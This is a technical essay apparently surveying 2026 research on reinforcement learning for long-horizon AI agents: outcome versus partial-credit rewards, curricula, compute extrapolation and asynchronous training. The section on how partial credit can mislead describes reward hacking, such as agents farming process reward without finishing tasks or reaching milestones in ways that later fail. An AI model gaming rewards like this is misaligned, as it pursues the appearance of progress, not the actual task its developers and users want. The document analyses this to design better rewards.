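| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No penalty for drift | 72.5% | −7.0 |
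| 8 rollouts per group | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch of rollouts | 62.1% | −17.4 |

The two largest differences are hard to interpret. The run with 8 rollouts per group had the same number of updates, so it trained on a quarter as many rollouts. It might have caught up with four times as many updates, and Pu and colleagues call testing this the most important open check on their central claim. Making two updates per batch doubled the number of updates and halved the data used for each, so the harm may not come from reusing old rollouts. Each row is a single training run, so the smaller differences could be partly chance.

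Partial credit didn't help here, but Pu and colleagues tested it only in groups of 32 rollouts. If their diagnosis is right, it should help most in groups of 8, where a pass-or-fail reward often gives no signal. If partial credit with 8 rollouts worked as well as pass-or-fail with 32, a developer would need only a quarter as many rollouts.

The full run took 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU-hours, or roughly $5,400 at $2 an hour. That is far less than the 100,000 GPU-hours of Khatri and colleagues' longest run. But for a fixed number of updates, the cost grows in proportion to the group size, and agent rollouts can be expensive. Pu and colleagues therefore cut the group to 16 for software repair.

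They also found that unreliable software can look like a failure of outcome rewards. If a server crashes during a good rollout, a pass-or-fail reward marks the rollout as a failure, and the update makes its actions less likely. Before they stabilized the AppWorld server, similar runs leveled off near 47 percent, and afterward comparable recipes reached 73 or 74 percent.

### The case for rewarding progress

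*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers have mainly responded to longer tasks by creating more detailed signals than outcome rewards alone provide. The popularity of this approach doesn't show that it is necessary.

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced BEACON, a method that divides a rollout at milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it. A program detects these milestones from the game's responses. Every action leading up to a milestone earns a reward that shrinks by 5 percent for each step between them. If the agent picks up a cup at step 6, that action earns 1 and the action at step 1 earns 0.77. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.

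BEACON then calculates two advantages for each action and adds them. The first compares final outcomes across rollouts, as in GRPO. The second compares the action's reward with the average reward per step over the same stretch of other rollouts that reached the same milestone. A good early action can therefore get credit even if the agent later fails.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld and grouped the tasks by the number of steps in the best solution.

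| Steps in the best solution | GRPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | Relative gain, 1.5B | Relative gain, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 76.7% | 96.8% | 26% | 13% |
| 5 to 7 | 73.9% | 87.0% | 18% | 19% |
| More than 7 | 53.5% | 92.9% | 74% | 39% |

BEACON's advantage was largest on the longest tasks, as Fu and colleagues' signal-to-noise theorem would suggest. But the results for the longest tasks are identical to those for a single type of task, in which the agent must find and place two objects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of task type.

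BEACON's relative gain also depends on the GRPO score it is compared with. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists a GRPO result of 71.4 percent on the two-object tasks for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, taken from another paper. Against that figure, the gain would be 30 percent instead of 74, though the two GRPO results may come from different settings.

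GRPO may also have needed more training. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rate reached 60 percent after 120 updates and about 73 percent after 150, when training ended, so it was probably still improving. BEACON learned faster, reaching 60 percent within 50 updates, but the experiment doesn't show that it would reach a higher final success rate if both methods were trained for longer.

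### Do small models need more guidance?

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on TravelPlanner, where an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that satisfies a list of constraints. A detailed reward gave credit for each kind of constraint. A staged reward began with that scoring and later switched to pass or fail.

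| Model size | Before RL | Pass or fail | Detailed | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3B | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7B | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

They conclude that small models benefit most from staged rewards, that larger models do better with a simple detailed reward, and that outcome-only feedback isn't enough. The staged reward ranked first for the two smaller models and last for the largest. But pass-or-fail rewards were never more than 3.3 points behind the best alternative, and with 1,000 test questions, chance alone could produce gaps of two or three points. The results are consistent with guidance helping small models a little, but they don't show that small models need it.

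Before any training on this task, all three models solved at most 0.1 percent of the problems, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given them almost nothing to learn from. The researchers first had each model imitate 1,198 successful rollouts by a stronger model, which raised the pass rates to those in the "Before RL" column. The difficulty of the training tasks also mattered. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9 percent after training on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, but only 25.9 percent after training on hard tasks alone.

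Detailed rewards hurt performance outside travel planning more than pass-or-fail rewards did. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 percent before RL, 36.7 percent after RL with the detailed reward, and 38.7 percent after RL with the pass-or-fail reward.

### Longer tasks and larger models

In two studies on harder tasks, pass-or-fail rewards failed entirely. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks, such as repairing a corrupted sales database, by starting from the correct result and damaging it. Because the correct state at every stage is known, a program can measure progress, Φ, from 0 to 1 after each turn. A rollout's total reward is 0.25 × its final Φ, plus 1 if it passes.

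In one example, a model attempted the same database task in eight rollouts. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of context (the amount of text the model can take in at once), and one finished the database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight a zero, while the progress reward ranks them.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a group size of 24. With a pass-or-fail reward, its average score on a separate set of computing and mathematics tasks stayed at 0.25. With progress rewards, it rose to 0.29. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6 to 11 percent, but these percentages imply a test of about 18 tasks, so the model solved only one more. Training with progress rewards also took fewer GPU-hours per update, 9.0 compared with 16.7.

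Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, sometimes for 300 or more tool calls. Their first attempt used a pass-or-fail reward and never beat the model they started from. They then rewarded the number of tests passed, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal tasks, rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent. The second attempt also used different training tasks and began training the model that predicts rewards before the main model, so partial credit may not explain all of the improvement.

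Yang and colleagues still gave the reward only once, at the end of each rollout, so it was an outcome reward, though more detailed than pass or fail. Their result doesn't show that long tasks need rewards for intermediate steps.

### Cursor's hints

Cursor ran into the credit assignment problem with its commercial Composer models. Their rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor found that a final reward was a noisy signal of where a rollout had gone wrong. So it added hints to Composer 2.5's training, a technique it calls targeted textual feedback.

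Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final result. If the mistake lowers the chance of success from 50 to 49.5 percent, a developer would have to compare about 80,000 rollouts with it and 80,000 without it to see the difference clearly.

Cursor's hint in this case is a short reminder of the available tools, placed just before the mistake. With the hint, the model is less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to match those probabilities without the hint. Cursor used the same technique to improve the model's coding style and communication.

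Cursor trained Composer with both hints and an outcome reward. It hasn't published a comparison with and without the hints, so how much the hints helped is unknown. Its examples concern local habits, such as bad tool calls and confusing explanations, and it doesn't report that Composer failed to learn long tasks without hints.

### How partial credit can mislead

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for preventing a model from collecting partial credit instead of finishing the task. The actions that earn the most process reward over the rest of the rollout must also lead to the best final outcome. A score based only on the latest step can easily violate this condition.

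As with Jia and colleagues' step rewards, the safe choice is to reward changes in progress, a method called potential-based shaping. If an agent raises its progress from 0.5 to 0.75 and then undoes the work, it gains 0.25 and then loses 0.25, for a net reward of zero. If it were instead rewarded for its level of progress at every turn, an agent that stayed at 0.75 for 20 turns would collect 15 points without making any further progress. When Hu and colleagues tried rewarding the level, more rollouts ran out of context before submitting.

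Their own reward isn't completely safe either. A passing rollout always earns more than a failing one, but a model that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. A model that passes 10 percent of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 60 percent of the way averages 0.15.

Rewarding agents for the number of tests they pass can cause a similar problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, rollouts kept getting longer because an agent could keep working to pass a few more tests. They didn't see this with the 122-billion-parameter model.

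The method of combining step scores also matters. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that adding them up is a main cause of reward hacking with models that score steps. Suppose one solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two steps that each score 0.9. Adding the scores favors the first solution, 1.9 to 1.8, despite its bad step. Using the lowest score instead favors the second, 0.9 to 0.1.

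BEACON's results show that the final outcome still matters. When Wang and colleagues kept the milestones but removed the comparison of final outcomes, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 91.4 to 23.4 percent, far below plain GRPO. The model had learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. On WebShop, a simulated online store where milestones track success more closely, the rate fell less, from 75.6 to 67.9 percent.

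A developer can limit these risks by using partial credit only where outcomes give no signal. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching situations it hasn't seen before, but only in groups where every rollout failed. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes other methods that correct failed rollouts using known answers or bring in outside guidance, but it still identifies exploration on hard tasks as the central problem.

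### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments. The starting pass rates come from the test tasks, because most of the studies don't report them for the training tasks.

| Study and test | Model size | Rollouts per group | Pass rate before RL | Length of a rollout | After pass-or-fail reward | After best partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 14B | 32 | 23% | about 42 turns | 79.5% | 77.7% |
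| Pu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 9B | 16 | 31% | up to 80 turns | 47.9% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 1.5B | 8 | 4% | up to 30 steps | 72.8% | 91.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, ALFWorld | 7B | 8 | 15% | up to 30 steps | 77.6% | 94.5% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, TravelPlanner | 1.5B | 8 | 7% | about 9 tool calls | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Wu, Sun and colleagues, TravelPlanner | 7B | 8 | 20% | about 9 tool calls | 60.9% | 62.8% |
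| Hu and colleagues, computing and mathematics | 9B | 24 | 6% | up to 64 tool calls | 6% | 7% |

The number of turns doesn't explain the disagreement, because partial credit helped most on ALFWorld, where rollouts were shorter than on AppWorld. Model size doesn't explain it either. Pu and colleagues' software-repair run and Hu and colleagues' run both started from Qwen3.5-9B, but Pu's improved greatly with a nearly pass-or-fail reward, while Hu's didn't improve at all, despite its larger groups.

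The starting pass rate is a better explanation. Qwen3.5-9B already solved 31 percent of the bug-fixing problems, so if all the problems were equally hard, nearly every group of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. On Hu and colleagues' test, the same model solved 6 percent of tasks on average. By the formula, a group of 24 attempts should still be mixed about 77 percent of the time. But the model solved the same 6 percent whether it had one attempt or five, so it apparently solved one task every time and never solved the others. In that case, no group would contain both outcomes, and there would be no training signal despite the nonzero average. Hu and colleagues' model was also trained on only 264 tasks and tested on tasks from another source, which may have made improvement harder to detect.

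Group size and the amount of training probably explain part of the difference between the AppWorld and ALFWorld results. Pu and colleagues used 259,200 rollouts, while Wang and colleagues used 19,200. Partial credit may mainly reduce the number of rollouts needed. If so, it would look essential in a short run but unnecessary in a long one.

The studies also gave different kinds of partial credit. Pu and colleagues counted the tests that passed at the end and gave every action in a rollout the same advantage. This can separate a near miss from a complete failure, but unlike BEACON's milestones, it can't show which actions helped. Milestones might therefore still have helped on AppWorld, even though partial credit based on tests had only a small effect there.

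None of these studies fairly compared pass-or-fail rewards, partial credit at the end of the task, and rewards for reaching milestones. A fair test would train the same model separately with each, using the same total number of rollouts and trying several group sizes.

### Dozens of turns, not days

The average rollout in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run had 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens. Each of their software-repair rollouts had a 90-minute limit. Hu and colleagues' training tasks are long by the standards of public training sets, and a strong commercial model took a median of 12.4 minutes on them. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with tens of turns where the agent runs code and a program checks the result.

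The formula shows why success at this length may not carry over to much longer tasks. To get a mixed group about 80 percent of the time when successes are rare, a developer needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rollouts. In the constant-error model, 99 percent reliability per step gives a pass rate of 4.9 percent on a 300-step task, so 32 rollouts are enough. On a 1,000-step task the pass rate is 0.004 percent, and the developer would need about 37,000. At 99.9 percent reliability it would be 37 percent, and a group of four would do.

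## Must a model train on tasks as long as those it will be given?

A model may need to train on long tasks to do them well, or the skill it learns on shorter tasks may carry over. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can work through 3 million tokens on one task. If the agent has to train at that length, each rollout takes at least ten times as much compute as one of 300,000 tokens. If skill carries over, the developer can train on shorter tasks and run long rollouts only when someone uses the model.

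Experiments so far suggest that models often improve on tasks somewhat longer than those they trained on, but that training on single steps doesn't teach them to link many steps together.

### Chaining easy problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks by chaining short problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplies a number in the next question. In one chain, the model works out a babysitter's pay, uses it as the price of a wallet, then uses the money still needed for the wallet as the number of pages in a letter. The model earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

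They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. This progression from easy to hard tasks is called a curriculum. Three comparison runs used the same total compute without a curriculum. The table shows accuracy by chain length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
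| No RL | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Random mixture of one to five | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curriculum up to two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
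| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

After training on single problems, the model got 86.8 percent of them right. If errors were independent, it would have solved 75 percent of two-problem chains, but it solved only 37 percent. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the success rate at step *j* as *p* × σ*j*, where *p* is the model's accuracy on a single problem and σ*j* is its reliability at tracking and reusing earlier results. The figures for two-problem chains imply a σ of about 0.5 both before RL and after training on single problems, and about 0.8 after the full curriculum.

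Much of the curriculum's benefit came from short chains. After training on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 8.6 percent of five-problem chains, and two more stages raised this only to 9.8 percent. The model also began to solve chains of six to eight problems, which were not in its training data, but it solved only 2 to 4 percent of them.

Accuracy on pairs fell from 35 to 13 percent after training on the random mixture, even though the mixture included many single problems and pairs, which the model already solved often enough to learn from. A lack of rewards therefore can't explain the drop. Training may have become unstable, and a better-tuned mixture might come closer to the curriculum's results.

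The curriculum also helped with harder problems. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, which is still only about three of the 30 problems. Ordinary RL on GSM8K raised it to 6.9 percent. On propositional logic puzzles, the curriculum raised accuracy from 22.9 to 47.1 percent, while ordinary RL lowered it to 12.4 percent.

### Why a curriculum avoids the exponential cost

By Fu and colleagues' theorem, a model that trains only on full-length tasks can need exponentially more rollouts as the tasks get longer. In the curriculum that Motwani and colleagues analyze, the model moves on to a longer task only once it has nearly mastered the latest step. To finish with a 50 percent pass rate on 50 steps, it has to get each step right about 98.6 percent of the time. By the time it trains on step 40, it completes the first 39 in more than half its rollouts, so it gets plenty of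 practice at the new step. If the model must reach a success rate *c* on *H* steps, the allowed error rate per step, ε, and the number of rollouts needed per update, *N*, are

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H} \qquad N \propto \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \propto H$$

*N* now grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Total compute can still be large, because longer tasks also mean more stages and longer rollouts. If every stage takes the same number of updates, the total grows as the cube of the length, so tasks ten times as long take about 1,000 times as much compute.

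The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that training on shorter tasks can't improve σ for a later step. It therefore can't show that a developer can skip the longest tasks, because its curriculum ends with training at full length. The experiment is more encouraging, because the model improved on chains longer than any it had trained on.

Long training examples are often scarce, and Motwani and colleagues also tested whether more compute can make up for the shortage. Curricula with somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones reached about the same accuracy as an even split, but training on them required processing more tokens.

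### Cutting off twelve-hour tasks

A curriculum can also raise the time limit in stages. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, which can take more than 12 hours. During RL, they cut rollouts off after 2 hours at first, then after 4, then after 6.

Before RL, Liu and colleagues trained the model to imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These were too long for the model to process at once, so they split them into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task and the paper, and did the same with the RL rollouts. They then tested the model on PaperBench, where a judge model uses detailed rubrics to grade attempts to reproduce 20 papers.

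| Stage of training | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long attempts | 55.9 |
| RL with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| RL with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| RL with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The final model did better than Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open model that scored 51.3, but worse than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 69.8. Imitation accounted for 17 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

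The results don't show that the longer limits caused the gains from RL. Each increase in the limit came with more training, and Liu and colleagues don't report a run that used the same compute with the limit kept at 2 hours. Gains from training on shorter rollouts may carry over to longer attempts, since the average test attempt already took 8.9 hours before RL, longer than any RL rollout. But the first two RL stages added only 1.4 points each, which could be chance with 20 papers.

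KLong's reward also gave partial credit, so it was far from a pure outcome reward. A judge model scored each piece of a rollout separately, grading whatever code existed against a rubric that another AI agent had written from the paper and its official code. A pass-or-fail reward would have given nearly every truncated rollout a zero. The experiment therefore supports combining staged time limits with partial credit, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards alone would be enough.

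The RL stages brought only small gains on other tasks. The model solved ten more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified than it had after imitation, and eight of the 48 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, up from seven.

Training on longer attempts can make a model worse at short tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with horizons from 4K to 16K. The 16K agent was the most persistent at recovering from errors, but it also kept working on tasks it had already solved. On a simple web-scraping task, it often produced a working script and then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

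### Improving beyond the compute used in training

If skill carries over to longer tasks, a model should keep improving when it gets more compute per task than it had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, calls this "compute extrapolation". A model without it might train with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task and gain nothing from using a million.

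One unusually long rollout in training shouldn't count as experience with long tasks. Tillman therefore measures extrapolation from a cutoff, *N*, chosen so that 99 percent of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than *N* FLOPs each. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope is the actual gain beyond *N* divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 40 to 60 percent and the model reaches 50, the slope is 0.5.

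Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't extrapolate to tasks longer than those they trained on, and that developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in fields where a model can recognize partial progress, such as mathematics or cybersecurity.

Outsiders can't check this directly for commercial models, because developers don't publish how much compute each training task used. A model that keeps improving up to a million tokens may be extrapolating, or it may have trained on million-token rollouts. METR (2026) gives some reason to think that new models gain most at high spending per task, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent. Either extrapolation or training on long rollouts would fit that pattern.

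*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is better evidence because its training lengths are public. It argues that ordinary RL discourages extrapolation. A rollout earns a reward only if it finishes within the token limit, so the model learns to stop by then. If it continues past the limit, it has to reason from a longer text than it ever saw in training, and it often becomes repetitive. According to the paper, earlier methods that changed the training data stopped helping at about three to four times the training length.

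Their method has the model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, write a summary of at most 2,048, discard the rest and start again from the summary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40 percent on HMMT, a mathematics competition, with a test budget of 16,000 tokens, and nearly 70 percent with 512,000. If 16,000 tokens is the training cutoff, the model can benefit from a test budget at least 32 times as long.

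Much of the improvement came from the summaries themselves. With a budget of 192,000 tokens, the original model scored 56.7 percent using summaries without extra training, and the trained model scored 66.3 percent. The training also reused stored summaries from earlier rollouts, so the model practiced continuing long attempts that were already several rounds in, even though it never generated one very long rollout during training.

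This may be a practical compromise for developers, who could train on short stretches that start from many points in a long task. But Wu, Qu and colleagues tested it on mathematics and science questions, where a short summary can hold most of what the model needs. An agent halfway through a large software project may need details that a summary leaves out.

### Why models fail when a task gets longer

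If a model's chance of error is the same at every step, it needs no special training for long tasks, because small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then test whether the error rate stays constant.

In one experiment, models received a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was one of execution. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Larger models lasted longer, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

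To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history contained no errors, smaller models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same way it began, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

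Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made them less likely to imitate their history. But the experiment removed their earlier reasoning from the text at each turn, and removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, so the result doesn't show that RL was the cause.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900, so a difference between 99.99 and 99.95 percent accuracy per step would account for the fivefold difference in length.

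OpenAI probably didn't train GPT-5 on sums of 2,000 numbers, so the result suggests that reliability can carry over to unfamiliar long tasks. But adding numbers is much simpler than agent work, where the model has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

### Longer tasks in 2026 experiments

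Later experiments found less consistent benefits from scale. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) used four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems to test models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The models' chance of success fell roughly exponentially with problem size. Larger models could handle larger problems, but doubling the number of parameters less than doubled the problem size they could handle.

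Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, used correct examples rather than RL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to process tables with a sequence of tools. After training on 4-step tasks, the model completed all 20 test tasks that had 4 steps, 5 of 20 that had 8, and none that had 16. A model trained on 16-step tasks completed 17 of 20 at that length.

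This is weaker evidence for training at full length than it appears, because the 4-step model completed 18 of the 16-step tasks when Nie and colleagues hid the contents of tables it didn't need for the next step. It had learned the individual actions but couldn't apply them when earlier results filled the screen. Hiding the other tables also showed the model which one it needed. When Nie and colleagues named the relevant table but left all of them visible, the model completed 7 of 20, so the hint explains only part of the improvement.

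A newer and larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 16 of 20 tasks that were each 16 steps long, with everything visible and no training on such tasks. It made at least one invalid call in every run but recovered from most of them. A general ability to notice and correct errors can apparently substitute for training on tasks of a particular length.

Nie and colleagues also fine-tuned that model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After training only on short tasks, it completed 26 of 30 short attempts but 5 of 30 long ones. With longer tasks added to the training, the model chose the reference action 82 percent of the time instead of 70, but completed only 27 of 90 attempts overall instead of 46. The long tasks also covered different subjects from the short ones, so length may not be the reason for either result.

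To isolate the effect of length, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, used tasks with the same decision rules that differ only in the number of actions. Models trained with a reduced horizon did better on longer versions. But the methods for reducing the horizon include combining several actions into one and dividing a task into subgoals, which may help for reasons other than the shorter length.

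### An experiment that would separate the two possibilities

The most direct test would train one model on short tasks and another on long ones with equal RL compute, then test both at lengths neither had seen. Motwani and colleagues ran a small version of this test, comparing training on single problems with training on chains of five. Both models solved almost none of the chains of six to eight problems. The original model had solved only 3.6 percent of five-problem chains, so the model trained on them had few successes to learn from.

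A better test would start from a more reliable model. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time passes 82 percent of 10-step tasks and 45 percent of 40-step tasks, so both training runs would contain many successes and failures. At 90 percent per step, the pass rates are 35 and 1.5 percent, and the run on long tasks might fail only because the model rarely earns a reward.

With equal compute, the model training on 10-step tasks would get about four times as many rollouts as the model training on longer ones. Both models would then attempt tasks of 80 and 160 steps that follow the same rules. If the model trained on short tasks did at least as well, the longer rollouts would have been a waste of compute. If the other model stayed ahead, and its lead grew as the test tasks got longer, it would have learned something from long tasks that it couldn't learn from short ones. A third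 run that began with short tasks and ended with a few long ones would show whether that much long training is enough.

Each run would need to be repeated several times, because three of Nie and colleagues' models that differed only in random seed completed 35, 45 and 49 of the same 50 tasks. The experiment would also need more than artificial chains of short tasks. A week of software development involves deciding what to build and when to abandon an approach, and training on a chain of a hundred small bug fixes doesn't give a model practice at those decisions.

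## What else limits training on long tasks?

Training on full-length tasks requires time, a supply of tasks and a reliable way to check the results, and more chips alone don't provide any of these. If a rollout takes 12 hours and each update has to wait for one to finish, 1,000 updates take 500 days. At that pace, the 10,400 updates in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take about 14 years.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

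Extra chips let a developer generate more rollouts at once, but they do little to shorten each one, because the model has to produce tokens in order and often has to wait for a program to finish before choosing its next action. Liu and colleagues considered RL on full 12-hour tasks infeasible, which is partly why they cut off KLong's rollouts after 2 to 6 hours.

When an update needs a complete batch, it has to wait for the slowest rollout. If 99 percent of rollouts take one hour and 1 percent take ten, a batch of 128 has a 72 percent chance of containing at least one slow rollout, in which case the whole batch takes ten hours. If each rollout has its own share of the chips and only one rollout is slow, the chips are busy about 11 percent of the time.

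Khan, Ahmed and colleagues point out in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) that these delays get worse as groups grow. This is another drawback of large groups, which Pu and colleagues recommend for hard tasks. Khan and colleagues therefore adjust the group size during training according to how often slow rollouts occur.

Long rollouts also get slower and need more computation per token as they go on, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A rollout of *L* tokens involves about *L*²/2 comparisons, so one ten times as long needs about 100 times as many, while most of the model's other work grows only tenfold. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a sparse form of attention that selects the most relevant earlier tokens, which cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor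 of 1.5 to 2.

Cursor keeps the text shorter by training Composer 2 to summarize its work and continue from the summary. Dividing a million tokens into ten stretches of 100,000 cuts the comparisons between tokens to a tenth, if we ignore the summaries. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so training discourages summaries that lose information the model needs later.

### Training while rollouts continue

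In asynchronous RL, one set of chips generates rollouts continuously while another trains on the finished ones. GLM-5's developers used this method for agent tasks. Their training software starts an update once enough rollouts have finished and periodically sends the new parameters to the chips generating rollouts.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) sends new parameters after every update without waiting for unfinished rollouts. Generation pauses briefly, then each rollout resumes where it stopped, using the updated model. A long rollout may therefore start with one version of the model and finish with a much later one.

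If the trainer updates the model every ten minutes, 1,000 updates take a week instead of 500 days, and the model changes 72 times during a 12-hour rollout.

Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 128 H100 chips, using 48 to generate rollouts and 80 to update the model. The model reached the same rewards about twice as fast as with a conventional method that alternated between generating rollouts and making 32 updates. The researchers partly estimated the conventional method's speed, so the twofold gain doesn't come from a direct comparison of two complete systems.

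The gain came from keeping the chips busy rather than from learning more per rollout. Piché and colleagues note that with very large amounts of compute, the limit becomes the time needed to generate a rollout and get a response from the environment. If each attempt takes 12 hours, only 14 can run one after another in a week. The model can therefore learn from a finished attempt and then complete another at most 13 times, however many attempts run in parallel. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* discusses scientific and robotics tasks whose feedback can take hours or days. Faster chips may hardly shorten that wait.

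Even a fixed time limit can leave chips idle. KLong's rollouts often reached their limit together, so the judge model had many to evaluate at once while the chips that generated rollouts sat unused. Liu and colleagues therefore started the next rollouts while the judge was still working, and carried unfinished rollouts over to the next round.

### Correcting for an outdated model

The basic RL update assumes that the current model generated the rollouts. In asynchronous training, an older version wrote some or all of the text, so the rollouts contain too many of the choices that the old version favored. A common correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

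$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model generated it. If the probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the token appears twice as often in old rollouts as it would in new ones, so it gets a weight of 0.5. If the probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.2, the weight is 20, and one token could dominate the update. PipelineRL therefore caps the weight at 5.

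GLM-5's developers exclude a token if its ratio is too far from 1. They also discard a whole rollout if its oldest part came from a model version too many updates ago. But a strict age limit is hard to combine with long tasks. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards rollouts more than one update old. If age is counted from the start of a 12-hour rollout, the system can make only about one update every 12 hours, which brings back most of the original delay.

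The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that excludes the stale tokens but keeps the rest of the rollout, provided enough of it is fresh. The model then gets less training on the early decisions in long rollouts, which may be the ones that determined the result. The report also warns that short rollouts finish first, so early updates can contain too few long ones. The model's developers therefore generate a large stock of rollouts before the first update and then choose a mix of lengths for each batch.

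Group-relative methods make the problem worse, because a finished rollout must wait for the rest of its group. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use one rollout per task and train a second model to predict the expected reward, as PPO does. On mathematics problems with Python tools, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while their method stayed stable for about 1,000.

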